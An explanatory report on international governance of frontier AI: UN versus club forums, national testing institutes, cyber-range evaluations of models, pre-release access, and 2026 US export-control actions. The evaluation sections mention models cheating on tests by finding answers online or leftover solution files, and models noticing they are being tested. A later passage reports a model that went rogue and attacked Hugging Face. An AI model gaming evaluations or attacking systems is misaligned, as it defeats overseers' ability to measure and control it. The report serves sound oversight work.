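# Technical capacity, model access and confidential information in international AI governance

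## What handling frontier AI risk asks of an international forum

International governance of frontier AI is governments' joint effort to limit the harm that frontier models could cause. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but a cyber attack or disease outbreak that a model made easier could spread to other countries. Governments therefore discuss AI in a growing number of forums, from a network of national institutes to UN bodies, and they disagree about which forum should handle the gravest risks. Some prefer the United Nations, where every state has a seat, while others prefer smaller groups such as the G7.

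Much of the argument is about the principle of who has a right to take part, but there is also a practical question. Suppose a company has trained a model but not yet released it, and a test indicates that the model could give real help to someone planning an attack on a power grid. Which forum can learn of this, check whether it is true, and act in time?

The test in this example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it, for instance in cyber attacks or biology. Its result, called a finding, can range from a one-line conclusion to the full methods and transcripts. Testers outside the company can produce a finding this early only if they have pre-deployment access, meaning they can use the model before its public release. Among international forums, a universal body is one that every state may join, and a club is one that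 chooses its members.

Concern about such cases now extends well beyond the countries that build the models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that incidents of AI models hacking into websites prompted the UN and Barbados to hold a summit on AI safety in November 2026. By his count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from nearly 50 the year before and three in 2017.

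### The venues

Testing is mostly national work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models. So does CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. CAISSI works through agreements with developers. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a survey for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

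These two and their counterparts elsewhere make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The Network is based on a mission statement rather than a treaty. In that statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, planned work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The statement qualifies each of the four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members may share results from their domestic evaluations but are not obliged to. In December 2025 the members adopted the present name and made the UK coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. UK AISI's *International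 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network has since completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's abilities and keeping results comparable.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It serves the EU's member states. Unlike a voluntary agreement, the Act is binding law, under which the Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself.

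Two older clubs also deal with AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty-based group of about forty mostly rich democracies, which decide whom to admit. On AI, it drafts principles and common classifications, including a taxonomy of incidents, and collects developers' reports under a voluntary scheme that the G7 started. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU attending) has no founding treaty or permanent staff; its leaders meet to agree on political direction. It can include outsiders in its meetings while its members keep control of who joins. At Évian in June 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, France included AI executives in the leaders' working lunch and brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

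A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, who serve a three-year term ending in February 2029 and issue an annual report (Minkara, 2026). Their mandate is to synthesise existing research, not to test models. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance receives those reports and lets governments compare experience. All 193 UN members may attend. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Dialogue cannot adopt rules that bind developers, and its present mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

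### The dispute over venue

China bases its case for the UN on equality between states. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) told the meeting that launched the Dialogue that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has an equal right to contribute to decisions, and that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He called the UN the "main channel". He also asked states to resist "overstretching" the concept of national security, which is the reason a government would most likely give for refusing to share findings with another.

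Beijing has kept to this line. Its ambassador in Geneva repeated the "main channel" formula at the first Dialogue, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). A Chinese position paper, as Fudan University reports it, opposes replacing international governance with "small-circle governance". China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, open to all countries. Chinese diplomacy also addresses frontier risk. In July 2026 the chair of China's main AI conference asked leading companies to equip their models with guardrails and warned of threats to finance, electricity and telecommunications, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). He backed the UN's central role as well, but did not say who would test the models.

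Many developing countries share the preference, but with a different emphasis. In a statement delivered by Uruguay at the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026), the UN bloc of developing countries, joined China in calling the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The bloc sees AI primarily as a development issue and says governance will fail if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. Its four priorities were capacity-building, voluntary financing, turning discussion into practical projects, and coherence among UN bodies, and did not include access to dangerous-capability findings. Tanner and colleagues report a similar pattern in the consultations before the Dialogue, where governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. Countries that demand an equal role in governance are therefore not necessarily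 demanding access to every evaluation.

Western governments differ in their positions, and the United States objects to global governance as such. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios saying in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI cannot thrive under bureaucracies and centralised control. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) adds his view that governance should stay local and follow national interests. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US was alone in pushing back at the UN, but also notes scepticism about voluntary compacts. Yet the US belongs to the Network, and in June 2026 it signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other states.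 It objects to central control but is willing to work with other governments when it can choose the partners and the terms.

The EU fully supports the UN forum, but it also belongs to the Network. In its statement at the Dialogue (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), the EU called broad participation essential and insisted that the UN Panel work free of outside pressure. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has presented the Dialogue as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7, so the choice between the UN and smaller groups is less stark than the speeches suggest.

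The nearest thing to a common text for the club approach is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl. It came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held in Paris on 9 November 2026. Nine governments signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK), as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and see a role for the Network in making methods and results accessible to more countries. The US Treasury secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but neither the US nor China was among the first to sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British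 prime minister offered UK AISI's expertise and the Japanese prime minister asked for more exchanges between countries on risk assessment.

Club members cite expertise most openly when they make the case for clubs. The Network's founders described their institutes as technical organisations, and agreement among people who already run evaluations is a sensible place to begin. Members mostly address trust indirectly, by making exceptions to what they will publish. The Paris signatories promised to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a shared public repository, but did not say how they would handle the sensitive ones.

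Handling frontier AI risk also requires speed. Speaking to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled the common criticism that the UN can take up an issue only once its members agree enough to do so. But she pointed out that UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013, well ahead of many other organisations. Clubs can also be slow. The G7 updated its reporting scheme for developers in May 2026, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

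Capacity and secrecy can be sincere constraints, reasons for exclusion, or both. Technical capacity does not explain the membership of the Network, which includes Kenya, home to no frontier developer, but not China. The UN Panel's first report puts about 15% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in China, second only to the roughly 75% in the US. China is presumably kept out by rivalry and the distrust that comes with it, which may be a good reason to withhold the details of an attack method but is a poor reason to tell Ghana or Uruguay that they lack experts. Motives are mixed on the other side too, because a Chinese government that asks for equal participation would also gain from seeing what American testers learn about American models. Public statements cannot settle who is sincere, but they do make it possible to test whether the constraint is real and whether the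 objection would survive its removal. A universal body without testers could hire some, and if a government still objected, capacity was not its main concern.

### Four abilities

To handle the power-grid case, a forum would need to be able to obtain the model, test it, protect and share confidential information, and decide in time. It need not do all of this with its own staff. A participant in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra conductor. But somebody has to do each of these tasks, and the forum would depend on the goodwill of others for any it did not do itself.

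Testing a model takes specialists, computing power and skill in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to bring out the model's full ability. An evaluator who does this poorly can report that a model is harmless when a determined attacker would get much more out of it. Gill described countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks as "deeply uneven". At the Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

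Even skilled testers need access to the model. Before release, it is held on the developer's computers, and the developer or its home government can refuse access. Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker quotes as a former member of the UN Panel, said that a few companies and the governments that host them hold "the brakes". A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order does not provide for access by foreign institutes or international bodies, and even British access to unreleased models came into dispute that year.

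The forum must be able to keep sensitive findings from leaking while still sharing them with those who need the warning. A finding about a power grid, for example, could itself help an attacker. Canada's institute has suggested an approach to its Network partners that UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive material such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber attack and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. This works for publication but does not settle which governments should receive the withheld material, and the Paris signatories went no further than exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

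The last step is the decision, which might be to warn grid operators, request a delay to the release, or jointly demand stronger safeguards. At the close of the Barbados summit, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is fast by UN standards, and his successor would have to see it through, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The American access window closes after 30 days at most, but the two sessions of the Global Dialogue are ten months apart.

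## What it takes to run a frontier evaluation, and who can do it

Testers first decide which harm to look for. They then design tasks, agree with the developer on how much access to the model they will have, try to bring out its full ability, compare it with human experts, repeat the runs and decide what the results mean. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a useful example of the whole sequence because it gives the number of attempts and the limits of the setup along with the scores. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the institute tested it before release.

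### From a threat to a set of tasks

The testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, what they can already do and where an AI model would help them. For the power grid, it might describe a criminal group that has got into one office computer but lacks the skill to go further. Writing a threat model takes AI experts and people who know the threat, such as security professionals for cyber attacks, biologists for disease, and sometimes intelligence officers. UK AISI can draw on all of these. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

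Not every evaluator uses such "risk models". The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), a summary of talks among Network members, treats their use as an open question, since some tests only measure performance on a public benchmark. A benchmark score may be enough for a company choosing a product, but a government that has to warn somebody needs to know what the score means for a particular kind of attack.

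UK AISI turns its cyber threat models into two kinds of task. The first is a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each narrow task tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines many, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

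Even good evaluation tasks become less useful over time. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Once the strongest models solve nearly everything in a suite, evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Tasks can also leak into training data, after which a model may score well from memory, so evaluators keep some questions or answers private. An institute therefore cannot rely on a test it bought once and needs a standing team to keep writing new tasks.

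### How much of the model the tester gets

The most basic level of access is the ordinary customer interface. It shows what a casual user could get with safeguards in place, but when the model refuses a request, the tester learns little about whether it could have complied. Developers can instead supply a version with reduced safeguards, which is closer to what an attacker would have after getting around them. American testers get such versions, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026).

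Some testers can also read the model's reasoning traces, the working text it produces before it answers. These help testers tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, misread the task or chose not to try. They may also show that the model recognised it was being tested, which can change its behaviour, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in the trace.

Fine-tuning access also lets the tester train the model on additional examples, as a well-funded attacker might, and measure how much ability that adds. This requires machine-learning engineers and suitable training data, which is itself dangerous if it can make a model better at attacks.

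The deepest level of access is to the weights, the model's trained parameters. A tester who holds them can alter the model, examine its internal workings and run it without the developer watching. But the tester then needs enough computing power to run a frontier model and premises secure enough to protect what may be the developer's most valuable property. Running a model independently also introduces errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a poorly configured copy can perform worse than the original in ways that overall scores do not reveal. Deeper access is therefore most useful to institutes that already have strong technical and security capacity, whatever their agreements with developers allow.

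Evaluators also need secure premises to protect classified intelligence and to contain the model. If a threat model draws on classified intelligence, the test has to take place somewhere cleared for it, and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 provide for testing in classified settings. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A government laboratory that tests a model's ability to break into networks has to make sure that the model attacks only simulated networks.

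### Why weak elicitation understates risk

Elicitation depends on prompts, tools, the scaffold (the software that lets a model act over many steps) and how much text the model may read and write. Testers count that text in tokens, fragments of a few characters each. In the Mythos Preview test, UK AISI explicitly told the model to attack, connected it to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expects it would have got further with a higher one.

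The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) shows how much the token budget matters. To track progress over time, the study limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the token limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. With the limit removed, it also solved the sixth every time. An evaluator who could afford only the smaller budget might have wrongly reported that the model could not reliably do the sixth task.

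Success in a test is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. A model that completes an attack in a sound test can do so, at least under those conditions. Failure may reflect the model's limits, but it may also result from a bad prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or too small a budget. Testing institutes also work to deadlines, while attackers can keep trying for as long as they like.

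Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The Network's *Best Practice* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Testers can avoid it by keeping separate sets of tasks: two to five for first experiments, roughly 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Testers need to read the transcripts to catch this, and for long runs they need software to help.

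### Human baselines, repeated runs and interpretation

A score of 73% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are, so UK AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert. It has timed people on over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. The gaps are widest for the six longest tasks, where the answer matters most. These have only a few human timings because each one takes a scarce specialist at least a full working day. Comparisons with humans can be even harder in biology. In a human uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only what they would normally have, such as internet search, then measure how much better the first group does. This requires volunteers, supervision and, for practical work, a laboratory.

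A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones". It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, testing one model on one range ten times can take up to a billion tokens.

Even so, ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate was 30%, an evaluator that could afford only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes, and might have told its government that no model could yet carry out such an attack.

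The last step is interpreting the results. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. UK AISI did not claim that the model could break into well-defended networks. Its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Officials who read only the headline could easily miss these limits, which any warning to grid operators would need to reflect.

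The second range, "Cooling Tower", comes closer to the power-grid case because it includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it, but because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. A reassuring finding can also become outdated within weeks, even without the release of a new model. UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported in May that it had completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six.

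Small differences between scores also need careful interpretation. In a later comparison on expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). Mythos Preview's score was also lower than the 73% UK AISI first reported. A government that received only the two Mythos Preview scores could not tell whether the model, the tasks or the settings had changed. To find out, it would also need a description of the methods and staff who could understand it.

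### The British and American institutes

UK AISI has the money to do all of this. The British science and technology department, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million over an unspecified period. If the government spread that evenly over the same four years, the institute's annual budget would rise by half. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, access to unreleased models, and priority use of national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also publishes steadily, including reports on individual models and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

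CAISSI is much smaller than the British institute, even though most frontier developers are based in the United States. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the British institute at almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer includes $10 million that CAISSI has borrowed from a federal technology fund and is spreading over two years, which raises its annual funding to about $15 million.

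Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told a congressional hearing that the experts CAISSI needs can easily earn more in private companies. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to make CAISSI permanent, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, but his bill provides $20 million.

CAISI does not lack technical ability. Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. One published evaluation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones.

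In April 2026, however, the White House removed CAISSI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above CAISSI, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In June the administration reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The Associated Press found in November that CAISSI had not resumed publishing these reports and still had no permanent leader.

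Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings. Others hope, with some reason, that being near the president could bring it more money and attention. CAISSI tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted their export earlier in the year, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

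Other governments will see the same change differently. They can judge the methods of an evaluation that a technical office publishes, but they must largely trust an unpublished conclusion that reaches them through the White House. Outsiders can't examine the rules behind that conclusion either. In November the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

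The halt also makes the two institutes harder to compare. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI has done more of the useful work, but doesn't prove it, because a centre that tests in classified settings may report its findings only to its own government.

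### Other evaluators

The EU AI Office's legal powers allow it to leave much of the testing to developers and check their work. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act makes this easier by requiring companies that follow it to show that their evaluations are internally valid, hold up outside the test setting and can be reproduced. Checking this takes less computing power than rerunning every test, but it requires people who have run such tests, because a result can look sound on paper even when the testers did too little to draw out the model's capabilities.

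Singapore has focused much of its effort on the products that businesses build on top of models. Its authorities publish a starter kit for testing such applications, and the testing software Moonshot also comes from Singapore. Within the Network, its institute wrote the paper on how to test whole AI systems in realistic settings, rather than the models inside them (AISI summarises it). Japan has been prominent in testing across languages and helped lead the joint exercise described below. This expertise is useful, but little of it concerns whether an unreleased model could attack a power grid. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), calls UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models, and nothing in the public record of its partners' work suggests a rival.

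China has no single counterpart to UK AISI. Several state-linked institutes and universities test models there, and some of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. They do not take part in the Network's exercises. British and American testers have examined Chinese models that anyone can download, but they cannot learn from those tests what Chinese testers find in unreleased models. If a Chinese tester found that one of those models could help attack a power grid, it could not use the Network to warn London or Tokyo.

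### What the Network has tested together

The Network's joint exercises show what its members can do as a group. In one, the institutes tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants, and Australia as a contributor. These are nine of the Network's ten members, and the department does not mention the tenth, the United States.

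Testing across languages suits a group of institutes. Safeguards that developers have tuned mostly on English may fail in another language, and no single institute has fluent speakers of every language that matters, so a smaller member can contribute language skills that the largest cannot easily hire. Australia's part also shows how small some national teams are, since it brought in researchers from five outside organisations, including a university institute, a security company and the national science agency's data arm.

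A second aim was to make testing more consistent. Two laboratories can test the same model and get different scores for reasons unrelated to the model. They may have accessed it through different providers, which sometimes serve versions of unequal ability, given it different amounts of time to reason, or translated a prompt differently. They may also have used different graders. The grader is now often another language model, whose judgements testers need to check against those of people. By running the same test side by side, the institutes can find such differences before a government has to act on a disputed result.

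But this exercise tested how models respond to ordinary users in different languages, which did not require secret attack tasks or a threat model based on intelligence. Its success shows that nine governments can agree on a method and carry it out together, though not that they could jointly evaluate an unreleased model for cyber attack capabilities.

### What the 2026 guide settles

The Network's best-practice guide sets a common standard for automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers. Evaluators should decide beforehand what to measure and check that the tasks measure it. They should run each task several times, report the uncertainty, and state whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with its version and settings. If all members do this, one institute can examine another's result without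 guessing how it was produced.

The guide is real progress for outside evaluators, many of whom are starting from nothing, but it leaves out most of what the Mythos Preview test involved. It doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results. It also omits agentic evaluations (tests of models that act over many steps with tools, as on a cyber range), attempts to defeat safeguards, assessments that need domain experts, and human uplift studies. The members say much of their advice also applies to agentic tests, and they refer readers to other guidance for the rest. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they made agentic testing the priority for their next round of work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

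The members also have not settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation, run with less computing power, counts as good practice, or which steps a poorly funded evaluator should keep. As a partial answer, France's institute suggests that evaluators first ask which decision the work is meant to inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only where those show a signal. This is sensible for a small team but risky in dangerous-capability work, because a light test with weak elicitation is the kind most likely to miss a real danger.

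### Does the Network pool capacity?

The Network's ten members mostly do not pool their capacity, so a finding from one does not usually rest on the resources of the others. Members share methods and software, and in the joint exercises they divide up work that each can do at home. They have no common laboratory or computing budget, and no member gains access to an unreleased model because another has it. The closest technical relationship is between UK AISI and CAISSI, which have a separate memorandum on sharing research and model testing and have published joint work on how to analyse evaluation logs.

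The Network can be useful even to its weaker members. A small institute cannot repeat a test that uses a billion tokens, but three or four good specialists could read the test's logs and judge whether the conclusion follows. This would let Kenya or Australia check a British finding at modest cost. In a cyber evaluation, however, the logs are the most sensitive part of the finding because they record how the model carried out the attack, so the larger members would have to trust the smaller ones enough to share them.

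Countries outside the Network can also get what it has shared so far. The guide is public, and UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so the government of Uruguay or China can download both. Like most of the Network's members, it would still lack the unreleased model, the private tasks and the people to use them.

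## How evaluators abroad gain and lose access to unreleased models

Outside the EU, an evaluator in another country can normally test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Even UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). But the developer's consent may not be enough. By September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked two American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

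### What a voluntary agreement covers

Most access agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out what both sides intend to do but neither can enforce in court. The 2024 US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, the standards agency that houses the US testing centre, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026, so even the basic terms can change within two years.

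The best access of this kind starts well before a model is finished. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in versions the public could not use, along with internal security information. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the researchers tried to get around early safeguards and that the company changed its defences in response. Testers who start after launch can still find problems, but by then people are already using the model. Some outside evaluators have had less than a week with a model before release, while others have had more than 20 working days.

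An agreement helps only with models that the developer discloses. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the Trump administration, points out in *Expert Insights* that companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders learn about them. A developer could therefore keep every promise about pre-deployment access without showing evaluators its most capable model.

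Either side can end an agreement, but a developer can also withhold a model without doing so. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of a test in September 2026, it gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The institute continued to describe its arrangements with major developers as long-standing.

### Why developers agree, and why they refuse

A government institute can offer testing that a company cannot easily buy, especially where the threat models draw on government intelligence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies want to learn about such weaknesses before attackers find them.

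Outside testing also helps a company defend its reputation. When the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Its argument would have been much weaker if it could cite only its own tests.

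Developers may also hope to influence future rules. UK AISI's access lets it contribute to emerging international safety standards, according to The Indian Express, and a company that works closely with the institute can explain early on which requirements it considers impractical. A company that wants government business also has a reason to help with testing. In February 2025, the British government gave the institute its present name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Neither side presented the agreement as conditional on help with testing.

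The strongest reason for a company to refuse evaluators deep access is the risk of theft. Each outsider with such access adds another way for weights or design secrets to leak, and a government that collects this material from several companies becomes a target itself. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about US federal systems. It adds that companies in government reviews may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

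Testing can also delay a release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. When competition is that close, a company could lose customers during four more weeks of testing.

A developer may refuse access because governments can act on what testers find. UK AISI cannot recall an American product, but it could pass a worrying result to a government that can. A developer may also refuse because its home government wants it to, which became the main issue in 2026.

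### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government.

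The 30 days therefore end with the first release to partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which can come well before the public release. This gives the US government access first. The order neither mentions foreign evaluators nor excludes them. UK AISI could in principle be a trusted partner, but it would need the support of both the developer and the US government. The stated aims of partner access are also limited to secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and don't include further evaluation by foreign bodies.

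The process is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps as a result, since major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to reveal the risks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the administration met technology executives in early August to finalise the process, which applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

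Accounts differ on how voluntary the process is in practice. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an administration official as saying that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate if the companies have no legal duty to seek approval but expect trouble if they don't.

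### The June directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an export control directive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

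Anthropic received the letter on 12 June. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The basic facts come from Anthropic, which published its account the same day, and from a US official, who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government's reasons are less certain. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found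 only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Outsiders cannot judge who was right about the danger, because the government did not publish its evidence.

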